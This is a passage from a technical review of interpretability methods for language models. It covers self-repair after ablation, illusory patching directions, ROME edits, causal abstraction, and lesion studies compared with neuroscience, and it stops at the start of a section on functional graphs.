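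McGrath and colleagues ablated the model's layers one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and compared two measures. The direct effect is what a layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with all the other layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when the later layers can change in response to the ablation. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it might be expected to be at least as large because an ablation also deprives later layers of information.

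Later layers made up for the loss in two ways. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less when the attention layer supporting that answer was ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

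Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single heads and ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data and found self-repair for many heads, especially in later layers. Results were similar in models of other sizes and families.

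Individual results vary a lot around the averages. For the same head, self-repair can be nearly absent on one token and larger than the head's original contribution on another, in which case ablating the head improves the prediction. For some heads with a large direct effect, the size of that effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablating them.

Some self-repair needs no backup component. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this effect. On over 40 percent of the tokens they examined in Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron in the last MLP, which has 11,008 neurons, made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect. The strongest repairing neurons vary across tokens.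 In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of tokens.

Layer normalisation causes self-repair too. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Other components often push the stream in the same direction as the ablated head, so removing the head tends to make the stream shorter. Let $S'$ be the new factor and $\Delta DE$ the change in the head's direct effect. If no other component responds, the right token's logit changes by

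$$\Delta logit = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) logit + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the stream shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is then 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rescaling by 2 percent has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough because such fractions are hard to measure.

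If later components fully replace a head, it is unclear whether to call the head unimportant or important but replaceable. Researchers can usually still find the main components of a circuit, because replacement is usually partial and a few components have much larger effects than the rest, so they stand out even after losing much of their effect. Researchers are most likely to misjudge borderline components, which they may wrongly include or leave out if some have better backups than others.

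### Sudden silencing in songbirds

Brains also have redundant parts. *Methods matter*, a primer on ways of interfering with animal brains, describes two areas that control rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Each connects directly to the brainstem circuit that moves the eyes. An animal that loses one area has only temporary difficulties, but losing both causes lasting ones. As in an OR circuit, destroying each area while leaving the other intact would make both look unnecessary.

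An intervention can also make an area look more important than it is. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied Nif, a small area in the zebra finch brain. Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, an area that controls the timing of the bird's song. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, they usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were variable and unstructured, like a young bird's first attempts. The researchers permanently destroyed Nif in another five birds. These birds began to sing again two days later, and their songs were much as before.

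The birds had not sung in the meantime, so they couldn't have relearned the song by practice. Otchy and colleagues then destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost over 80 percent of Nif on that side, activity in HVC dropped immediately and some of the first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the song had reliably returned to its old form, and the pattern of activity in HVC had largely recovered. A simulation suggested that HVC neurons had adjusted to the missing input, for example by becoming easier to excite. The researchers found a similar discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing motor cortex disrupted the skill, but rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed could still perform it when tested days later.

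Otchy and colleagues conclude that Nif's role in singing is permissive rather than instructive. HVC needs Nif's input to work normally at any given moment, but the input contains no information essential to the song. Karl Deisseroth, a neuroscientist and pioneer of optogenetics, said in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) that he was not surprised by the difference, since the brain operates on several timescales and any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

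The same distinction is useful for language models. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues suggest this as a reason their zero ablation results were noisy. Such a head would be permissive. Zero ablation would remove the constant and could do a lot of damage, while mean ablation would keep it. Patching between matched prompts would have almost no effect, because the head's output is nearly the same in both runs. Comparing the three results can therefore help show whether a head supplies information about the task or only a constant that later components need.

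The comparison with songbirds is limited because self-repair happens within a single run with fixed weights, whereas HVC took hours or days to readjust. Unless someone retrains it, an ablated model resembles the bird shortly after the drug injection, and any harm that the ablation does to later components remains. Rushing and Nanda call this harm downstream breakage, and they did not study it. One ablation may cause both repair and breakage, so the total effect can be smaller or larger than the component's own contribution.

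Even a full recovery of behaviour doesn't show that the original mechanism has returned. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC, a brain region songbirds use to sing. The birds' song was severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became highly similar to the original, but some of the neural activity remained abnormal.

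### Activations that no prompt produces

Models learn to handle the activations that real text produces. An ablation can create a combination of activations that no text would produce, so the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models actively repair themselves after an ablation. Layer normalisation's contribution made them more cautious, because it results from rescaling and needs no repair mechanism. They suspect that other cases of self-repair may also be side effects.

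How often this happens depends on the replacement. For one head of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2 percent of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Removing the head reduced the normalisation factor on 91 percent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. They also found that zero-ablating a head in the last layer, where only the normalisation could respond, sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token, and in those cases even the direction of the effect is an artefact of the method.

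Another difficulty with mean ablation is that an average retains whatever all the prompts have in common. An average over ordinary indirect object sentences would still contain the signal that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which removed that signal but preserved the grammar.

Patching in activations from a real prompt can still put the model in an unusual state, because the patched run mixes activations from two prompts in a combination that perhaps no sentence produces. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalisation factor fixed, patching single paths instead of whole components, or avoiding zero ablation. These measures keep the model closer to its usual states but can't guarantee that it stays there. An effect is more convincing if it appears with several kinds of replacement.

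### Patching a single direction

A head or an MLP usually carries many kinds of information, so researchers also patch part of its activation. They choose a direction in the space of possible activations, given by a vector $v$ of length 1, and replace only the activation's value along it:

$$a_{patched} = a + (v \cdot a_{source} - v \cdot a)\,v$$

where $a$ is the activation in the current run and $a_{source}$ is the one from the other prompt. A method called distributed alignment search finds a direction by training. It adjusts $v$ until patching along it changes the model's answers in the desired way.

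The search can find a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units have activations $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first unit ("disconnected") also contains $x$ but has no effect on the output, and the second ("dormant") could affect the output but is always zero.

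Suppose the current input is 1 and the source input is 5, and a researcher patches along the direction halfway between the first two units. The current activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5). The patch changes the current activations to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch switched on the dormant unit because the disconnected unit differed between the two inputs, and it never changed the unit that normally carries the number. But because the output matches the source input, it looks as if the patched direction carries the number.

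Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, and searched the activations at the last word for a direction that records this order. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to the name movers. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Its 3,072 hidden activations pass through a matrix that produces only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of their dimensions have no effect on later computation.

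They trained one direction in this MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8, then repeated each patch with part of the direction removed. In the MLP, they removed the disconnected part. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from all later components, so there they removed the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries. In the table, removing 100 percent of the logit difference means that the two names' logits are equal on average, and a higher figure means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

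| What the researchers patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, direction without disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, direction without ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

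In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole activation slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, all three patches had a similar effect, and the direction closely matched the one the name movers' attention is most sensitive to. The method can therefore find a direction that the model uses, but changing the answer isn't enough to show that it has found one.

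Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, although its input still contains the information. A search over thousands of dimensions can apparently find components that combine to produce the effect.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They say the proposed checks may therefore reject good explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

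The objection to the definition has some force in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if its three hidden units are described in rotated coordinates, the supposedly illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal. They reply that in a transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They also consider whether the MLP represents the order of the names in two places whose effects cancel. That would explain why patching the whole activation does so little, but they find it implausible that almost every MLP on such a path would contain a cancelling pair.

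The directions were tested on new names, objects and sentence templates, so simple overfitting is an unlikely explanation. The disagreement about definitions remains, but the checks are still worth running. If a direction works only with its disconnected part, and patching the whole component has no effect, the patch alone is poor evidence that the model uses that direction.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

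After their causal tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues developed ROME, a method for changing the facts they had located. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for instance, ROME changes the output matrix $W$ of one MLP to $W + ab^{\top}$. The edit adds a multiple of the vector $a$ to the MLP's output, and the vector $b$ determines the size of that multiple for a given activation. A successful edit at the traced location seems to confirm that the fact was stored there.

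Hase and colleagues undermined this argument in 2023 when they found that ROME also works on weights where, according to causal tracing, the fact isn't stored. So causal tracing isn't a reliable way to predict which layer can be edited successfully.

Makelov and colleagues explain how this can happen. They showed that in GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is often roughly equivalent to intervening on a single direction in the MLP's activations. After they removed the disconnected part of that direction, every intervention raised the new answer's probability by less than 0.1% of the largest possible increase. The edits could therefore work through a dormant pathway, whether or not the MLP had helped to recall the original fact.

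Causal tracing tests which activations carry the information in a particular run. An edit only has to add a suitable vector to the residual stream before later layers use it, and many layers can do that. A successful edit therefore can't confirm a traced location, and a successful edit elsewhere doesn't refute it. There is also a separate reason to doubt the traced location, because Zhang and Nanda found that its sharp peak nearly disappears with matched prompts.

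Makelov and colleagues also cite research in which editing one fact often failed to change others that follow from it. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. If it doesn't, the edit probably changed how the model reaches one answer rather than knowledge it uses in many contexts.

### From causal relevance to causal role

A patching effect that survives all these checks still shows only that the component is causally relevant, meaning that changing it affects the answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish this from the component's causal role, the operation it performs. They cite the songbird experiments and self-repair as reasons for the distinction, because in both cases the measured effect depends partly on how the rest of the system responds. They argue that to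 establish a role, researchers should state what operation they think the component performs and predict which later activations an intervention should and should not change.

Wang and colleagues tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. Patching had shown that these heads make the name movers attend less to the repeated name. They could do this by passing on the name itself (e.g. "John") or its position (e.g. the second name). The researchers built prompts in which the two signals conflicted and found that both had an effect, but position had the larger one.

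They then tested the duplicate token heads and induction heads, which supply the S-inhibition heads with information. Patching in activations from sentences with a different position signal had at least 88 percent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8 percent of that effect. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore mainly carry information about where the repeated name first appeared. This claim is much more specific than saying that the heads matter, and the first patching experiment couldn't have supported it. It is also specific to the task, because induction heads are better known for continuing repeated text.

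Knowing what each component does doesn't show how the components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice, in which an area on each side of the brain maintains a planned movement during a delay. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side couldn't have shown this, just as noising one half of an OR circuit can't reveal that the two halves are redundant.

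### Testing a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction, a framework developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, uses this kind of reasoning to test a whole algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm that might describe what the model does and matches each of its intermediate variables to part of the model's activations. They then swap a variable's value in the algorithm and the matching activations in the model, and check whether the two still give the same output.

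Suppose a model can add three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that it adds the first two and then the third. The intermediate variable is the sum of the first two numbers, and the researcher thinks a certain direction in the residual stream holds it. The current input is 1 + 2 + 3, and the source input is 4 + 5 + 7. In the hypothesized algorithm, replacing the partial sum 3 with the source's 9 changes the answer to 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher patches in that direction's value from the source and checks whether the model also answers 12. If the direction instead held the sum of the last two numbers, the patch would import 5 + 7 = 12, and the model would answer 1 + 12 = 13.

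Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the model and the algorithm agree. This test is stricter than checking whether a patch changes the answer, because the hypothesis has to predict which wrong answer each swap produces. The 74.8 percent figure for the trained direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream is a simple case, where the variable is the order of the names.

The result depends on how the researcher matches variables to activations. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, such as the single directions above, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted mappings can match any neural network to any algorithm. They also obtained perfect interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect object task with randomly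 initialised language models, which can't do the task.

This is possible because a sufficiently powerful mapping can run the algorithm itself. It can recover the original input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variables, make the swap, and then produce new activations that lead the model to the required output. The agreement then shows what the mapping can compute and almost nothing about the model. High accuracy is evidence for an algorithm only under an assumption about how models encode information, usually that they encode it linearly. Even linear mappings can mislead, since Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights.

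Running the same search on a network that can't have learned the algorithm, such as an untrained one, is a useful precaution. If that network scores nearly as well as the trained one, the score reflects the search rather than what the model learned. Testing rival algorithms with the same kind of mapping also helps, because two hypotheses may make the same predictions on the chosen prompts.

Hu and colleagues propose a broader standard that also covers the choice of component. They recommend treating that choice as a hypothesis, because the relevant computation may take place in single neurons, in circuits or in patterns across many units. They also want researchers to show that the model uses the information they find in a component, and to report how much the result depends on the measurement method. Hu and colleagues report no experiments testing whether following these recommendations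 leads to better explanations.

Finally, they recommend looking for what stays the same when the task, the training or the model changes. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes, although different components carried it out. A claim that models find the repeated name and suppress it may therefore hold more widely than a claim about which heads do so.

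## Do lesion experiments find specialised parts in language models?

A patching experiment usually concerns a single task. Neuroscientists who study patients with brain damage ask more broadly whether a part of the brain serves one kind of task, such as language, and not others. Researchers have recently asked the same question about language models. They ablate (or "lesion") selected components and test the damaged model on many tasks.

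### Localizers and double dissociations

A functional localizer is a short test that neuroscientists use to find the brain regions they want to study. To find the language network, they scan people reading sentences and lists of non-words, and choose the regions that respond more to the sentences. The non-words look similar and take equally long to read, so the difference should reflect language rather than vision. Because a localizer defines a region by its responses rather than its position, researchers can use the same test on different brains or different models.

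A brain region may respond strongly to sentences without being necessary for understanding them, so researchers also study the effects of damage. Suppose damage to region X leaves a patient unable to do task A but still able to do task B. Task A might just be harder, in which case any damage would affect it first. In a double dissociation, damage to X harms only task A and damage to another region, Y, harms only task B, so a difference in difficulty can't explain both results. For example, some patients can't recognise faces but can still recognise objects, and in 1997 Moscovitch and colleagues described a patient with the opposite problem.

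In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) call the double dissociation neuroscience's gold standard for modularity, meaning the division of a system into parts with separate functions.

### Does damage to language units spare reasoning?

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the language localizer to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. Each coordinate in each layer counted as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer has 131,072 units. They used a t-test to find the units that most reliably responded more to sentences than to non-words.

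They then zeroed the most selective units in ten models of up to 13 billion parameters. For comparison, they zeroed equally many units chosen at random from the rest, using three random sets per model. Zeroing 0.125 percent of the units lowered scores on language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, against 0.1 for random units. Before any lesion, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It still did so after they zeroed 1 percent of its units at random, but when they zeroed the same number of language units, it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

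Two other localizers gave mixed results. One contrasts hard and easy arithmetic to find the multiple demand network, which is active in people during difficult reasoning. The other contrasts stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find the theory of mind network, which is active when people think about what others think. If models had similar networks, lesioning them should do most harm on difficult maths problems and questions about false beliefs, respectively. The lesions provided evidence of a specialised multiple demand network in three of ten models and a specialised theory of mind network in four.

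These results don't amount to a double dissociation. In their paper, AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without its language units can't understand its input and therefore fails every task given in words. An article from EPFL, AlKhamissi's university, nevertheless compares the lesioned models to stroke patients with severe language impairments "while everything else is intact".

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports something closer to a double dissociation. The researchers tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 8 language tasks, 20 formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 physical reasoning tasks and 9 social reasoning tasks. Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with a small difference that changed the answer, such as "The key on the table" and "The keys on the table". They used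 attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the answer, and kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task.

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both tasks' lists of top neurons, divided by the number on at least one list. It averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. If each list had 1,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 230 in the first case and about 60 in the second, compared with about one for two random lists. The specialisation is therefore a matter of degree, since even tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of their top neurons on average.

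Han and colleagues then lesioned the top neurons of one task and measured the model's accuracy on another. They replaced each neuron's value with the one it would have had on the other prompt of the test pair, rather than setting it to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain of the lesioned neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
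|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 points is high partly because formal reasoning accounts for about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. If each domain counts equally, the average is about 19. For social reasoning, the difference between the two columns wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074).

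The language neurons look very selective, since lesioning them has an effect 44 times as large on language tasks as on the others. But the type of lesion probably exaggerates the contrast. A neuron that distinguishes "key" from "keys" may respond identically to "132 − 129" and "130 − 129", so swapping its values would barely disrupt it in the arithmetic test.

Zeroing avoids this problem, and the researchers tried both methods on Qwen2.5-32B. Lesions to language neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by 19.6 points with swapped values and 8.5 points with zeros, compared with 0.4 and 0.7 points on other tasks. Zeroing therefore reduces the ratio between the language and non-language drops from 49 to 12, which is still a clear difference.

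Damage to language units disabled the whole model in one study and left reasoning almost intact in the other. Lesion size probably doesn't explain the difference. In one demonstration, Han and colleagues zeroed 5 percent of the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B and asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without its top language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but reached the right physical conclusions. Zeroing its top physical reasoning neurons instead produced grammatical sentences with the wrong physics.

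The choice of contrast may explain more. Units that respond to sentences but not to non-words could be necessary for processing any meaningful text, including a maths problem. The language pairs in the larger study mostly differ in one grammatical feature, so they identify neurons that help the model choose between words such as "is" and "are". A model can lose that ability and still understand a question. The types of unit also differ. Every later layer can use a coordinate of the residual stream, while an MLP neuron only adds one vector to it.

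### Do grammatical tasks share a mechanism?

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the language itself, such as its grammar and the meanings of its words. Functional competence includes the reasoning and world knowledge people need to do things with language. In the brain, the language network supports formal competence, and other networks support much of functional competence.

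Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the same division in five models by finding circuits for five formal and five functional tasks. A circuit here is a small set of connections between heads and MLPs that can reproduce the model's behaviour on a task while the rest of the model receives activations from a corrupted prompt. The formal circuits overlapped little with the functional ones, but also little with one another, so by this measure the models had no single language network.

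The researchers did find a division between formal and functional circuits when they tested each circuit on the other tasks. Both types did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type. Apparently, two circuits can do similar work even if they share few connections.

The low overlap conflicts less with Han and colleagues' findings than it may seem. Their language tasks also shared few neurons, with an average overlap of 9.9 percent. They call the organisation modular because the language tasks' overlap with other domains was only 1.0 percent. Hanna and colleagues were looking for a unified network, which would require a high overlap among the formal tasks.

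The choice of tasks also affects the result. Five of the eight language tasks in the larger study test grammatical agreement, and three of those are variants of the same test, with phrases such as "this hat" and "these hats". Even very different forms of agreement seem to use the same units, as Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*. A set with so many agreement tasks should therefore show more overlap than a more varied set.

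### Do lesioned models make the same mistakes as patients?

Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage. Its symptoms range from halting speech to fluent speech with little meaning, and an accuracy score can't distinguish between them. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, therefore examined what damaged models write. They used five models of about one billion parameters and zeroed 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the weights in one of a layer's four attention matrices or three MLP matrices.

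The lesioned models responded to 20 prompts, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each response for 21 symptoms, such as repetition or unclear meaning. The researchers scored 112,426 responses from lesioned models this way, along with 6,000 human texts, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

MLP lesions more often made responses unclear, formulaic or off-topic, while attention lesions caused relatively more problems with fluency and word forms. This difference appeared in all three model families, but it was small. At least one symptom occurred in 59.4 percent of responses after MLP lesions and 56.8 percent after attention lesions, and the largest shift in a single symptom was 2.2 percentage points. Damage to early layers disproportionately affected grammar and meaning, while damage to late-middle layers caused more problems with fluency and word forms.

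The effects of some lesions resembled certain types of aphasia more than others. But models and patients differed greatly in how many symptoms they had and in which symptoms occurred together. Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasic symptoms depend on how the human brain learns and organises language, and do not result from damage to just any system that processes language.

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports a closer match on a single task. Lesions to a model that accepts images reproduced the errors stroke patients make when naming pictures, and some lesions reproduced an individual patient's complete error profile. The main exception was saying a real word that sounds like the right one, which the model did much less often than patients whose errors are mostly of this kind.

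Both results can be right. Picture naming allows only a few types of error, so among many possible lesions, one may well produce them in roughly the right proportions. Matching 21 symptoms in free text is much harder.

### Single neurons and combinations of neurons

Whether researchers find a specialised part may depend on the units they lesion. Suppose a network uses the sum of two neurons' activations for grammar and their difference for meaning. If the activations are 5 and 3, the sum is 8 and the difference is 2. Zeroing the first neuron changes the sum to 3 and the difference to −3, which damages both functions. Changing the activations to 1 and −1 instead sets the sum to 0 and keeps the difference at 2, which removes grammar and leaves meaning intact, even though neither neuron is specialised.

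Saha and colleagues look for this kind of separation at three levels. The strictest requires each function to have its own neurons. The second allows a rotation, as in the example, where the sum and the difference are directions at right angles. The loosest allows other linear transformations, so the directions don't have to be at right angles.

They tested the approach on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and are much simpler than language models. The networks had learned 11 tasks from cognition experiments. In one task, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another, it has to report which of two stimuli is stronger. The researchers lesioned the part they had found for each task and scored the pair. The score is high if each lesion harms its own task and spares the other.

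In networks with tanh activations, the score was 0.00 for groups of single neurons, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general linear transformation. A researcher who lesioned only neurons would have concluded that these networks had no specialised parts. In networks with softplus activations, the score was between 0.59 and 0.73 at every level.

Softplus flattens towards zero for negative inputs, much like the activation functions of many language models, whereas tanh treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically. This flattening may be one reason why MLP neurons showed clear specialisation in the study of 46 tasks. No activation function acts separately on the coordinates of the residual stream, so there is less reason to expect a single coordinate to have its own function. This could help explain why the reasoning and social localizers gave such mixed results.

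For language models, Saha and colleagues trained the transformation to separate grammatical structure from meaning. They then tested whether the grammar part could find sentences with the same structure, and whether the meaning part could find sentences with the same meaning. In one small model, the grammar part's advantage over the meaning part at its task rose from 0.33 with sorted coordinates to 0.85 after a rotation, on a scale where 1 means the meaning part never found sentences with the same structure. The meaning part's advantage at its own task rose from 0.16 to 0.67.

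These figures show that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model uses them separately. The researchers didn't lesion the language models, and they describe behavioural tests as a natural next step. Such tests matter because, as Makelov and colleagues showed, a search can find directions that the model doesn't normally use.

The choice of unit may therefore explain some of the disagreement between lesion studies, but the studies also differ in their models, tasks and types of lesion. To isolate the effect of the unit, researchers would have to lesion several kinds of unit in the same model and test it on the same tasks.

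### A microprocessor with game-specific transistors

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system engineers already understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

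Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they belong to circuits for simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that the game programs use. A transistor can look specific to one game merely because the other two don't need it during the test. Jonas and Kording therefore call it grossly misleading to conclude, by the logic of lesion studies, that the chip has a double dissociation between Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors.

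In 1993, Plaut and Shallice showed that graded damage to a neural network can produce crossed deficits even if the network has no separate modules, a finding that Roll and colleagues cite as a warning.

The physical reasoning neurons in the study of 46 tasks could be misleading in the same way. Seven of the nine physical tasks give two solved examples before the question and ask for one of two labels, such as "floats" or "sinks". Neurons that help the model choose a label from the examples would matter in all seven tasks, even if they had nothing to do with physics. Three of the nine social tasks also give two solved examples, which may partly explain why damage to physical reasoning neurons affected other domains more than any other damage did.

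Han and colleagues checked whether similar prompts could explain their results. When they grouped the tasks by shared neurons, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grouping the tasks by the meaning of their prompts gave at most 0.39. Two tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. But this effect was much smaller when they measured similarity using whole sentences (a coefficient of 0.14) than with the three measures based on single words or tokens (0.38 to 0.47), so prompt similarity may account for a good part of the overlap.

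They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. It showed only weak grouping, nearly all of it from language, so the prompts alone don't create the four domains. But a model that fails the physical tasks may also be unable to choose a label from two examples, so this result can't show whether the neurons in the larger models are specialised for physics or for the prompt layout.

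The comparison with the brain is also uncertain because the researchers assigned each task to a brain network based on what that network is generally thought to do, and they acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tested in a scanner.

### Controls for a lesion experiment

Random lesions of equal size show whether any damage of that extent would have had the same effect. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) compares lesions to neurons that seem important for recognising parts of speech with lesions to random neurons in Llama-3. For verbs, lesioning the seemingly important neurons changed 46.3 percent of the model's labels, compared with 4.5 percent for the random lesions.

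 AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same control for their language units.

Random units are a weak baseline, however, because most of them do very little. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds a second baseline, the units least active during the task, to check whether strong activity indicates importance. Han and colleagues report no random lesions, but their comparison between domains is stricter in one respect, because each lesion to another domain's neurons removes the same number of neurons that matter for some task.

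Researchers should also vary the size of the lesion, because selectivity can depend heavily on it. In Qwen2.5-32B, lesions in the study of 46 tasks became much less selective as they grew:

| Neurons lesioned | Drop in the same domain (points) | Drop in other domains (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

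A lesion can also be too small to have a visible effect. When Roll and colleagues ablated a single layer of a seven-billion-parameter model, they detected no symptoms, possibly because of self-repair. Symptoms appeared when they damaged several layers at once.

A third control compares lesions that do equal harm to the model's general ability. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) show why this is necessary. They zeroed 1 percent of the parameters in Qwen2.5-7B, chosen for their importance across languages. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. That far exceeds its vocabulary size, so the model predicted text much worse than random guessing would.

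Across six models, lesions of this kind also made the models' activations 60 percent worse at predicting brain activity in people listening to a story. But a model that damaged would probably fail almost any test, so the result is weak evidence of what those parameters specifically do. The researchers also lesioned parameters for a single language. Those results are more informative, because the models kept working and mainly got worse at predicting brain activity in that language's native speakers.

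One way to match general ability is to enlarge a random lesion until it raises perplexity as much as the targeted one, and then compare the two models task by task. Roll and colleagues did something similar when they compared attention and MLP lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms. The two kinds of lesion still produced different mixtures of symptoms.

Finally, researchers should test a lesion on tasks they didn't use to choose the units. This control would have exposed the mistake about the microprocessor. A Donkey Kong transistor passes the other tests, since removing a random transistor usually has a different effect and the chip can still run the other two games. But testing a few dozen more games would probably show that the transistor was also necessary for some that have nothing in common with Donkey Kong.

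Han and colleagues always selected neurons using one task and tested the lesion on another. A harder test would also change the layout and the type of answer, for instance by putting a social question into the layout of the physical tasks. Their rubber band question comes close because the model had to answer in its own words, but it is only one question.

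## How is a functional connectome graph built from activations?

To build a functional graph, researchers record a model's activity without altering the model. The procedure has six steps and closely follows brain imaging practice.

| Step | In fMRI | In a language model |
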